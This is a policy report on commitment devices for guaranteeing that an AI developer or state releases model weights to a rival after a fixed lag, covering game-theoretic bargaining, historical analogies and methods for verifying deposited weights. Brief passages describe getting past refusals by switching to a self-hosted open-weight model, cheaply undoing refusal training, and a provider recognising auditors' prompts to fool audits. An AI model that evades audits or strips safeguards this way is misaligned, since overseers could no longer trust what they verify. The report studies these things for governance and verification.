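# Commitment devices for guaranteeing delayed release of AI model weights

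## What a guaranteed delayed release is

A guaranteed delayed release is an arrangement in which an AI developer, or the state where it works, promises to give a model to someone else after a fixed delay, and takes steps in advance that make the promise hard to break. A company that is ahead can easily announce today that a rival will get its current model in a year and a half, but when the date arrives, it may prefer to keep the model.

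### Holding the weights

A delayed release hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as parameters for the strength of the connections in a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly. The weights are stored as files. *Grok 2*, a model that Elon Musk's AI company xAI used in 2024, comes as 42 files totalling roughly 500 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable hard disk. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model, study it and train it further.

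Most AI users never hold a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that the provider controls. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) explains that this hosted access lets the provider monitor use, end an account or withdraw the model. The paper also describes a case from July 2026 in which hosted access was not enough. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reconstructing how an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its team first tried leading hosted models, which refused requests containing the real attack commands, apparently because their safeguards classified the material as an attack. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), which it ran on its own system.

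Hosted users also depend on the provider's supply of chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching its model Kimi K3, also in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot published the weights later that month so that others could run K3 themselves. But its guidance recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run, and a state without a cluster of that size could have done little with the weights.

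A transfer of model weights cannot be reversed. The recipient can copy the files at almost no cost, and the sender cannot count the copies or delete them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that anyone with access to the weights can also cheaply undo the training behind the model's refusals. Irreversibility is a reason for caution about handing weights over, but it also protects the recipient, because nobody can break the promise to release a model once the recipient has a working copy. Anyone who wants to back out has to do so before then or hand over something other than the promised model.

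A leader might offer its older models to a rival for several reasons. One geopolitical motive given in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, is that sharing could calm competition by reducing what states think they would lose by coming second in an AI race. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a proposal for building artificial general intelligence jointly, similarly argues that countries outside the project have less reason to steal weights, spy, race or resort to brinkmanship if they benefit from it. Patell and Guest worry that a rival that feels threatened enough might even attack first. The leader also gives up less by sharing older models, since it keeps its newest. The next section discusses whether sharing would slow a race, using a formal model of technology sharing.

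### The running example

The rest of this report uses one fictitious example. A company in state A deploys a new model every 12 months, starting with M1 in month 0. State A has promised to give state B the weights of each model 18 months after its deployment. A is the sharer, B is the recipient, and the 18-month delay is the lag.

| Model | A's company deploys it | Release to B falls due | A's newest model on that date |
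|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | month 0 | month 18 | M2 |
| M2 | month 12 | month 30 | M3 |
| M3 | month 24 | month 42 | M4 |

Each release leaves B one generation behind A. Six months later, A's company deploys a new model, and B is two generations behind until the next release. State A makes the promise, but a company holds the weights, so A also has to make that company deliver them.

Eighteen months is a long lag by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October. If those gaps held, B could download a model roughly equal to M1 from another developer about a year before A's release was due. For a real bargain, the lag would have to be shorter or open models would have to be much further behind. The example uses eighteen months because it makes the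 dates easy to follow.

### Two kinds of commitment device

A commitment is a pledge about future action, and Patell and Guest define a credible commitment as one that the other side believes. Game theorists apply a stricter test, which is that keeping the pledge must be rational when the time comes. A's pledge fails that test if A would do better in month 18 by withholding M1. A's sincerity in month 0 is not enough, because by month 18 A may have a different government, or its government may have different aims.

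This is why people are interested in commitment devices, which are arrangements made now that remove a later choice or penalize breaking a promise. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the example of a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Patell and Guest quote the economist Thomas Schelling's statement of the general paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In the example, A wants something from B today, perhaps a slower race or less spying. B will give it only if B believes that M1 is coming. By giving up its freedom to withhold M1 in month 18, A gains something to bargain with in month 0.

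Patell and Guest classify devices for guaranteeing a different promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, but their categories also apply to the release of weights. One category, the foreclosure guarantee, removes the option of breaking the promise. For weights, this would mean that a copy of M1 leaves A's sole control before the release date and becomes readable in month 18, whatever A wants by then. This copy, usually encrypted, is called the deposit.

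The other kind of device leaves A free to renege (to break the promise by refusing, delaying, substituting a worse model or having the transfer blocked) but penalizes it for doing so. A public promise does this weakly, through reputation. A forfeit is stronger, because A places money, chips or another asset with an outsider and loses it if it withholds the weights. The forfeit must be worth more to A than what A expects in month 18 to gain by withholding, and nobody knows that amount in month 0. Patell and Guest doubt that sums large by today's standards would still matter to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. Money that A spends whether or not it later cheats, such as the cost of an expensive vault for the deposit, doesn't change its incentives in month 18. It isn't evidence that A will comply either, because a state that means to cheat would build the vault too.

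Designers have four main arrangements to choose from, and can combine them.

- In outside custody, A gives the deposit, or a key to it, to a custodian, an outside party that holds it until release. Under threshold custody several custodians hold parts of the key and a set number of them must act together, a relative of the suggestion in *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* that founder members of a joint project each hold encrypted chunks of the weights.
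- A time lock is encryption meant to become readable only after a set time. B could keep the locked file at home from the start, and in the purest version would need no custodian at all.
- A treaty trigger is a clause that makes release due on a date or after a named event. It opens no file by itself, so its force lies in what the treaty allows B to do when A refuses.
- A dead-man arrangement releases the weights when an expected signal from A fails to arrive. The Cold War offers a grim relative in the nuclear control systems, presumably built by the Soviet Union, that sensor readings alone could set off.

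### Six ways to renege

A sharer could escape its promise in at least these six ways, and a device that prevents one may not prevent the others.

1. A never makes the deposit. Month 18 arrives, the only copies of M1 are on the company's own servers, and B has a grievance but no model.
2. A deposits a false or weakened model. It might be an older one, a smaller imitation, or plain noise, since a properly encrypted file looks like random data to anyone without the key.
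3. A presses the custodian. Threats, bribes or a word with the custodian's home government may be enough to keep the deposit shut.
4. A government blocks the transfer. This could be A's own export-control office, acting after A's diplomats have signed, or the government of the country where the deposit lies. In July 2026 a writer for the AI newsletter Interconnects thought the likeliest next step was a ban or an indefinite delay on open-weight models above a certain capability. By September, according to the browser maker's report Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had debated a ban and declined it. That debate was about publishing weights, but a government with the power to stop publication could probably stop a shipment to B as well.
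5. A disputes that the trigger, the date or event that makes release due, has occurred. Its lawyers might argue that M1 was only a preview in month 0 and that the real deployment, from which the 18 months run, came in month 7.
6. A seizes the deposit back, by a raid, a hack or outright force. Patell and Guest see the same danger for assets in escrow, meaning assets that a third party holds for the parties to a deal, and they suggest that the holder could destroy the assets on noticing a breach. With chips or money this punishes the state that broke its word. With deposited weights it would do A's work for it, because a destroyed deposit never reaches B.

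### How far existing proposals go

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full design for releasing the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) on a set date. Several proposals include parts of such a design.

The closest proposal to a guaranteed delayed release is a law described in *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025). It would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it one to three months after deployment. The analog would share the large model's training data and objectives and learn from its outputs, but have only 0.5 to 5 percent of its parameters. Regulators could fine a laboratory that failed to publish, suspend its future releases or publicise the breach, and national AI safety institutes could audit its compliance reports. This combination of a duty, a deadline, audits and penalties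 is more than any other proposal offers. However, the law would need a regulator with authority over the laboratory, and no regulator has that authority over A and B. The proposal also keeps the analog small so that it cannot replace the large model commercially, whereas A has promised B the large model itself.

Some developers have voluntarily released weights late. In Commey's records, the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, came out 264 days after the model was announced, and Kimi K3's came out eleven days after its announcement. A voluntary date can also slip. When xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, it said that Grok 3 would follow within six months, according to Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Around the end of those six months, Musk answered "Yes" on X to a question about making Grok 3 openly available. TechBriefly's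 *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) presented the answer as fulfilling the pledge, but it was only a second promise. Mozilla's chart of leading models has a category for such cases, "weights promised, not shipped".

Research on release policy has mostly addressed other questions. Commey analyses a policy that gives selected defenders a model first and releases it to the public on a scheduled date, but assumes that the laboratory can commit to the schedule. Clare and colleagues divide benefit sharing into development resources, access to AI systems and financial proceeds, and do not include a dated transfer of weights. Patell and Guest sketch an escrow that would hold funds, chips or other assets as a forfeit, and call the idea speculative.

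*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking" for the opposite purpose, to restrict access to a model. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would stay unusable outside authorised settings until an oversight body granted a key. The weights would stay locked if that body did nothing, whereas a guaranteed delayed release needs a lock that opens even if nobody acts.

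Other writers would not want a fixed date. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) ties the release of weights to demonstrated safety. *Policy approaches*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, mentions a mandatory staged release, in which access widens as the developer evaluates the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects any precommitment to release weights regardless of the risks, and gives the example of a model with expert-level knowledge of viruses. These objections concern public release. A transfer to one state exposes fewer people to a dangerous model, at least until B's copy leaks or B publishes it.

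They still point to a real weakness in the strongest devices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments can backfire by preventing recourse when the stakes are high. Suppose that in month 15 testers find that M1 can guide a beginner to a dangerous pathogen. If A has truly removed its own choice, B still gets M1 in month 18. The usual remedy would be a stop clause, a rule that lets someone halt or postpone a release that is due. But A could also use that clause to keep a model it doesn't want to release, by claiming to have found a danger in it.

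## How strongly a sharer will be tempted to withhold

When the release of M1 falls due in month 18, A's decision turns on three amounts. Let E be what A gains by keeping M1 from B for longer. Let C be what B's side of the bargain is worth to A, for instance B's staying out of a race, which B will stop doing if A reneges. Let P be any penalty for reneging. If A looks only to its own interest, it releases the weights when

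C + P ≥ E

and withholds them otherwise. The promise A made in month 0 doesn't appear in the formula, except through P.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have studied it mostly in the context of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why two states would fight when some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state about to grow stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell shows more generally, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), that bargaining can break down if the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides gain by not fighting, even when neither side misunderstands the other. In the running example, if B expects that by month 18 A will be too far ahead to care what B does, B has no reason to hold back its own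 AI programme in month 0.

### A promise that enforces itself

If there is no penalty for withholding, C alone has to deter it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine when C is enough. Their paper is a July 2022 draft marked preliminary, and they do not seem to have published a later version, but it is the closest thing to a formal theory of the bargain between A and B.

In the game, two states each have a stock of basic AI knowledge, and the leader starts some number of units ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce one new unit of knowledge, and it may also cause a failure that hurts both states, such as an accident with a newly deployed system. Each discovery at the frontier has some chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a prize in every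 period and the loser takes a loss. The states also benefit from ordinary knowledge, splitting the value of any unit they both hold, while the leader gets the full value of any unit only it holds. At the end of each period, the leader can share any amount of its extra knowledge with the other state.

The two states may race, but they can also strike a bargain. The laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit of technology, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If the leader ever makes a discovery and shares nothing, or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing permanently. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research.

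Paying the laggard, B, may not keep it out of the race. If the leader, A, makes a single large payment, B can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail. Suppose B would give up racing once it fell five units behind, because its chance of winning would no longer justify the expense. At a gap of five, A would have no reason to keep paying. At a gap of four, B can see that A's next discovery may end the payments, so it does better to race while it still has a chance. A expects this and stops paying at four. The same reasoning then applies at three and at two, so the two never reach a deal. Shared technology avoids this problem because the gap never grows, so A's need for B's restraint doesn't decline as the transfers continue.

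Stafford and Trager find cases where cash payments work and sharing does not, and cases where both work. Payments fail where sharing succeeds when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when the payments will stop. If discoveries are rare, even a leader one step from cutting off payments may keep paying for a long time.

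A harder question, which matters for the whole scheme, is whether model weights behave like knowledge or like cash. In the game, a unit of knowledge is something that the next discovery builds on. The weights of M1 let B run M1, adapt it and use it in research, but they do not include the data or methods with which A's company trained M2. If B dissolved its research teams and let its chips age while it collected releases for several years, it would have a good model but no means of rejoining the race, and A could stop sending weights without much fear. For the bargain to enforce itself, B has to keep enough staff and computing power to make its threat believable, which A may not like. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement might require the leader to hand over all its research product up to a certain date. That resembles a release with a fixed lag but covers far more than weights.

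### A case with numbers

Stafford and Trager illustrate the bargain with one set of values. A payoff next period counts for 0.95 times as much as the same payoff this period. Research yields a discovery with probability 0.4 per period, and each discovery has a 0.1 probability of being the breakthrough. Each state that does research causes failures with an expected harm of 0.25 to each side. A unit of ordinary knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, the winner's prize is 1 per period and the loser's penalty is 4. On average, a discovery takes two and a half periods and the breakthrough takes ten discoveries, or 25 periods.

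The paper plots the result as a graph, and the amounts behind it can be worked out from the rules. Suppose A has just made a discovery and must decide whether to pass on an older unit. At a discount factor of 0.95, an income of 1 in every later period is worth 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19 today. A unit that only A holds is therefore worth 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 to it, and a unit that both hold is worth half that. So A gains about 8.6 by withholding, however large its lead. But A also loses when B starts racing again, because B will rediscover things that A had to itself, cause failures of its own and perhaps reach the breakthrough first. This loss shrinks as A's lead grows.

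| Gap | A gains by withholding | A loses when B races | B's prospects if it stays out | B's prospects if it races | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 11.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 | B races |
| 2 | 8.6 | 9.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 | both cooperate |
| 3 | 8.6 | 8.1 | −2.4 | −8.2 | A withholds |
| 4 | 8.6 | 7.3 | −2.4 | −10.2 | A withholds |

All amounts are present values in units of one period's research spending, and B's prospects exclude the income from what it already knows. B's prospects are negative when it stays out because it is then sure to lose the race, and losing costs 4 × 19 = 76 when it happens. When B is one unit behind, its chance of winning is good enough that it prefers to race. When B is two units behind, it would rather take the technology, and A still fears B enough to share it. At a gap of three, A no longer fears B enough to share.

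Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In this case, A's promise fails when A's lead is large, which is when B most wants A's technology. But the temptation to withhold is modest. At a gap of three, A gains only about 0.5 by withholding, and however large its lead, the gain never exceeds about 2.2, or roughly two periods of research spending. A forfeit of that size would be enough to keep A sharing.

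Raising the stakes can make a leader less tempted to withhold. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 and change nothing else, B is willing to stay out at every gap, but A withholds at every gap because it no longer fears a race. A leader's promise to share is therefore less reliable if it thinks it could tolerate losing.

### What the result rests on

The values are illustrative. Nobody has estimated them for real states, and the game measures gaps in discoveries, so the table cannot give a safe lead in months. The conclusion that a leader with a large lead will break the promise also depends on the values chosen. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard who is far enough behind drops out anyway, and there is no race for sharing to prevent. If failures are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing at any gap, just to keep the laggard from running dangerous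 experiments. The leader breaks the promise at large gaps when ordinary advances are valuable relative to the failures they cause. That seems the more realistic case, given how much companies now earn from models well short of any such breakthrough, but this is a judgement about the world that the game cannot test.

The gap between A and B can also grow while the lag stays fixed. If A's company makes one important discovery every six months, an 18-month lag keeps B about three discoveries behind. If AI speeds up its research to one discovery every three months, the same lag keeps B six behind, and sharing may no longer be in A's interest even though A has kept to every term of the agreement. Economic feedback could widen the gap further. A report from RAND, the American policy research institute, tracks gaps between two economies in technology, deployment and hardware to model how a temporary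 technological lead can become a lasting one. Transferring old weights directly addresses only the technology gap.

In the basic game, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two versions. In the first, B can do research in secret, and the bargain still holds for some parameter values, for example when the breakthrough is far off or failures are very damaging. The second is closer to a delayed release. B cannot see whether A has discovered anything, so A owes B one unit every fixed number of periods. This deal can collapse even if A is honest, because A may have nothing to hand over after a run of bad luck, and B cannot tell bad luck from cheating. The running example mostly avoids this problem because A's company has already deployed M1 when the 18 months start, so B knows there is something to release.

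Stafford and Trager's historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and were to get help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. They added the promises of civilian technology after objections from other states, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. This fits the idea that leaders in a technology share it with rivals who are close enough to worry them. It is weaker evidence that leaders keep sharing, and Stafford and Trager cite some historians who doubt that the United States saw the treaty as such a trade.

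### When the sharer changes

In the game, A wants the same things in every period. In their study of an American pledge of restraint, Patell and Guest describe two ways a real state can change after making a promise. They call these the power shift and type shift problems.

As A's AI makes it stronger and richer, E may grow while P stays at the level the two states set in month 0. Damage to A's reputation is a weak penalty here. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Other governments punish a promise-breaker by dealing with it less generously later, which hurts less if it no longer needs them. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a government that meant to keep the first model really worth keeping might release M1, M2 and M3 on time, just as a trustworthy one would.

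A type shift changes the aims of the state that is weighing the amounts. The standard theory of costly signals calls these aims, which others cannot observe, the state's "type" and treats them as fixed. But governments lose elections, and officials who remain in office change their minds. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect a state's aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within its reach. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a series of releases. If, to take an invented figure, A's government had a one-in-ten chance each year of becoming one that would withhold, and never changed back, B would have about an 85 percent chance of receiving M1 in month 18 but only about a 69 percent chance of receiving M3 in month 42.

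A penalty that grew with the stakes would deal with a power shift. A type shift requires more, because B has to consider every government A might have by the release date. Patell and Guest conclude that even a highly aggressive government must stand to lose more by breaking the pledge than it would expect to gain. The alternative is to make the pledge impossible for later governments to break.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

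In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research space-based and other defences against nuclear missiles. Within a week he said a future president could offer the system, which did not yet exist, to the Soviet Union. He meant this as reassurance, because a shield that only one side had might let that side strike first and survive a weakened reply, and a shared shield would not. The idea was not popular even at home. In a televised debate in October 1984, his opponent Walter Mondale said he sharply disagreed with giving the Soviet Union such advanced technology.

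Reagan proposed legal terms for the offer in a July 1986 letter to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Both sides would confine themselves to research and testing through 1991. After that, a side that wanted to deploy a defence would have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of negotiation produced no agreement, either side could deploy anyway after six months' notice. This was a weak commitment because the side ahead in the technology only had to make an offer, and could keep the technology by letting the talks fail.

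The two men met at Reykjavik that October and came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. Reagan again promised to share the defence. According to the American memorandum, Gorbachev answered that he could not take this seriously. He said the United States would not sell his country oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy machinery, and that sharing SDI would be a "second American revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the programme if he thought its benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev asked instead for a limit that would bind from the start, confining tests of space-based defences to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

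Gorbachev could doubt the promise without thinking Reagan a liar. He was judging the American state by what it already did, and a state that withheld dairy equipment was unlikely to hand over its most advanced military technology. A ten-year plan made in 1986 would also have run until 1996, and by then two more presidents had taken office. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, so the promise was never tested, and the episode is evidence only about whether such a promise is believed. It does suggest that A could take the small step of approving ordinary chip and software sales to B. If A's export-control office is refusing those sales in month 0, B has fairly strong evidence that the same office won't let M1 through in month 18. Approving them would not prove that M1 was coming, because of the power shift.

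### How long the weights are worth withholding

A's temptation to withhold M1 grows with its lead and shrinks as others catch up, because A gains little by keeping M1 from a state that can download an equivalent model. Several groups have measured how long catching up takes.

Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each major open-weight release, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in early November, and it widened because the best open score had not improved since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. Mozilla estimates an average lag of about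 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, a capability gap about as wide as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Cyber capabilities matter more to a state worried about its security. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in this area, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate rests on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In the other tests, models had to attack simulated networks from start to finish. On one network, which takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours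 by AISI's estimate, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

AISI also warned that its figure could not predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They soon did. By late September, five months after that announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model could also build complete exploits on its own. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's slightly longer estimate of the cyber gap for the same model. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and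 American test, found Kimi K3, another leading open model, significantly below the newest frontier models.

These figures may make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to what B would get.

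Even with a ten-month gap, E would be close to zero by month 18, and A would probably keep its word without a commitment device. But B would hardly care, since the release would bring it almost nothing new. The temptation to withhold a model and the value of receiving it decline together, so if the lag is long enough for A to honour easily, B probably won't offer much in return for the release. At 2026 rates of catch-up, a bargain worth making would need a lag of perhaps three months, and A may still have a great deal to lose by releasing the model then.

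Open models could also stop catching up, because they depend on some developers choosing to publish and governments allowing it. If those developers kept their next models closed, or a state banned publication, M1 might still be unmatched in month 18, and A's reason to withhold it would return after both sides had signed. A might even press for such a ban. Public scores also leave out unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so A's real lead may be longer than outsiders can measure.

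In Stafford and Trager's game, a state gains knowledge only from its own research or from its rival, so the game does not model downloads. Downloads would narrow the gap between A and B, which should make A more willing to share, since B is a more dangerous competitor when it is closer. They could also bring B within one step of the lead, where, with the values above, B would reject the bargain and race.

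## What must be deposited, and how to check that it is the real model

Suppose A and B have settled on a lag, and A has agreed to put each model outside its sole control before the release date. They still have to define what A hands over, and B needs a way to check that the file marked M1 is really M1.

### What a usable deposit contains

To run M1, B needs the tokenizer and the inference code as well as the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads, and with the wrong one M1 would produce nonsense. The inference code describes the network and carries out its calculations.

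If A deposits the weights without the settings used to run them, B may get a noticeably different model from the one A's customers used. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of commercial services, each pair offering the same model, and could tell the two services apart in 14 pairs. The differences came from numerical precision and the low-level software that runs on the chips. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that one company's version of Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, differed from Meta's own weights about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. TokenRhythm Technologies, which built the auditing method *API-TAIL* (2026), notes that providers rarely document their sampling settings or the standing instructions they add to each request. It found one developer applying a fairly strong penalty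 against repeated words on its own service.

A's product may also depend on supporting systems, such as a search tool or a second model that checks M1's answers. B could build its own search tool but couldn't easily replace the second model. A promise of "the weights of M1" covers neither, so the agreement has to list them.

### Keeping to the wording

A can weaken the model and still claim to have delivered it. For example, A could deposit a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and can perform worse. A four-bit copy of M1 is arguably still "the weights of M1". A could also train the deposited copy further to make it worse at chip design or cyber defence.

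Another trick is to put M1's name on an older or smaller model. This already happens commercially. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46 percent of the services failed an identity check. In one case, a model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

A might also honestly deposit M1, the model it offers the public, while keeping a stronger one for its own research. This would not break the agreement, because in the running example A owes B only what it deploys.

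More precise wording helps prevent the first two tricks. A could promise to deposit the exact version that served most paying customers in the first month, at the same numerical precision, and every later update sold under the same name. Someone still has to check that the deposit matches this description.

### Depositing at deployment or on the release date

If A hands over M1 only in month 18, its commitment is an ordinary promise, because A keeps every copy until the day it is tempted to withhold one. If A instead deposits M1 in month 0, when it deploys the model, a change of mind in month 18 matters much less. The drawback for A is that the deposited copy spends 18 months outside its sole control, and M1 is still A's newest model for the first 12. A thief who obtained the copy and its key could use M1 immediately.

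As a compromise, A could publish a fingerprint of the file in month 0 and deliver the file itself in month 18. The fingerprint would expose a swapped model, but A could still refuse to deliver anything.

Early deposit also makes the model easier to check. In month 0, the public is using M1, so an inspector can compare the deposit with the live service. By month 18, M2 has been out for six months, and A may have withdrawn M1.

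A deposit protects only the models already in it. Suppose A deposits M1 and M2 on time, then stops making deposits just before it deploys M3 in month 24.

| Month | What happens | Still on deposit | B's newest model from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A deploys and deposits M1 | M1 | none |
| 12 | A deploys and deposits M2 | M1, M2 | none |
| 18 | B receives M1 | M2 | M1 |
| 24 | A deploys M3 and deposits nothing | M2 | M1 |
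| 30 | B receives M2 | nothing | M2 |
| 42 | M3 would have fallen due | nothing | M2 |

If A makes its last deposit in month *d* and the lag is *L* months, the last transfer comes in month *d* + *L*, however well the custodians do their work.

B does gain a warning. It can see in month 24 that A has stopped depositing models, but it doesn't fall behind the promised schedule until month 42, so it has 18 months to rebuild its own research. If A deposited models only on their release dates, B wouldn't learn of the breach until month 42. The warning also means that A starts to lose C, the value of B's cooperation, as soon as B reacts in month 24, but starts to gain E, the benefit of B's not having M3, only in month 42. A government that discounts the future should find that trade less attractive than refusing to release a model on the day it falls due.

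A short lag removes much of this protection. If the lag were about three months, based on 2026 rates of catch-up, and A's company still deployed a model every 12 months, nothing would be on deposit for nine months of every year. A could leave the agreement during those months, and B would have no weights still to receive. Depositing every update as well as every new model would fill some of the gap. State A could also forbid its company to launch a model until the custodian had issued a receipt for it, so that the company could not deploy first and dispute the deposit later.

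### Fixing the file with a hash

The easiest check is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A publishes the hash of M1 in month 0. In month 18, B calculates the hash of the file it received and compares it with the published one.

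For a large model, A can hash the file in pieces, hash those results in pairs, and continue until one value remains, called a Merkle root. An inspector can then check one piece against the root without having the others. The same root should also cover the tokenizer, code and settings, because otherwise A could swap them later.

A matching hash shows that the delivered file is the one A committed to, but not that it is the real model. A could publish the hash of a weak model, or of random noise, and then deliver that file. If the deposit is encrypted, a matching hash also doesn't show that the promised key will decrypt it, a problem that falls under time locks.

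### Having the custodian run it

A custodian can catch the crudest frauds by decrypting the deposit, running the model on its own machines and asking it questions. If the answers make sense, the files are complete and the key works. Software escrow firms sell comparable checks for ordinary programs. For a frontier model, the custodian needs a large cluster of chips, and A has to trust the custodian not to keep a copy of the decrypted weights.

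The custodian could also give the model standard tests, but test scores are a poor guide to its identity. A could train a weaker model on the test questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes benchmark evasion among the ways providers can hide a swap. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much two services' answers differed and how much their scores differed on a coding test. Some pairs gave quite different answers but scored about the same, often because both did badly.

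### Comparing its answers with the public service

A better test of identity is to send the same prompts to the deposited model and to A's public service, and check whether the answers could have come from the same model. Because language models generate text partly at random, even identical copies will give different answers, so the comparison has to be statistical.

Gao and colleagues call this model equality testing. They collect several answers to each prompt from both sources and count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. Then they calculate

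difference = (agreement within the service's answers) + (agreement within the deposit's answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two sets).

If both sets of answers come from the same model, two answers from different sets should agree about as often as two from the same set. To decide how large a difference in agreement is suspicious, the auditor simulates the test many times with answers from the reference model alone and sets the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

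Researchers designed these tests for the opposite problem, where the auditor has the true weights and suspects the service of cheating. The comparison works equally well in either direction, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the deposited weights or the service's model is the false one.

| Method | Answers per audit | False alarms | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 from each source: 10 for each of 25 prompts | 5% by design | Median of 77% for quantized or watermarked copies; 100% for a different model, but about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family |
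| *API-TAIL* | 200 from the service | at most 6.9% on 26 honest services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of the answers replaced |
| Zhang and colleagues | set in advance by a small pilot | 1.7% | 85% on average, with three tenths of the answers replaced, for pairs of models that differed enough to test |

These numbers make a lazy fraud risky. Gao and colleagues could usually detect retraining as light as a single pass over 1,000 examples. In 2024, they audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. At that price, a custodian can collect far more than 250 answers to reduce the chance of missing a fraud.

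*API-TAIL* is weakest at detecting a close relative of the real model, which is what a careful cheat would deposit. With ordinary user settings, it almost completely missed the previous release of the same model family when that release came from the developer's own platform. Even with a quarter of the answers replaced, it detected the substitution only 7 percent of the time. The method also starts by removing any shift that all the answers share, which makes sense for catching a provider that mixes two models but could hide a difference if the entire deposit is another model. The test by Gao and colleagues is better suited to checking a deposit.

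A also controls the public service, so it could cheat by recognising the custodian's questions and answering them with the weak model it had deposited. The public service's answers would then match the deposited model's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which a provider recognises an auditor's questions and sends them to the genuine model.

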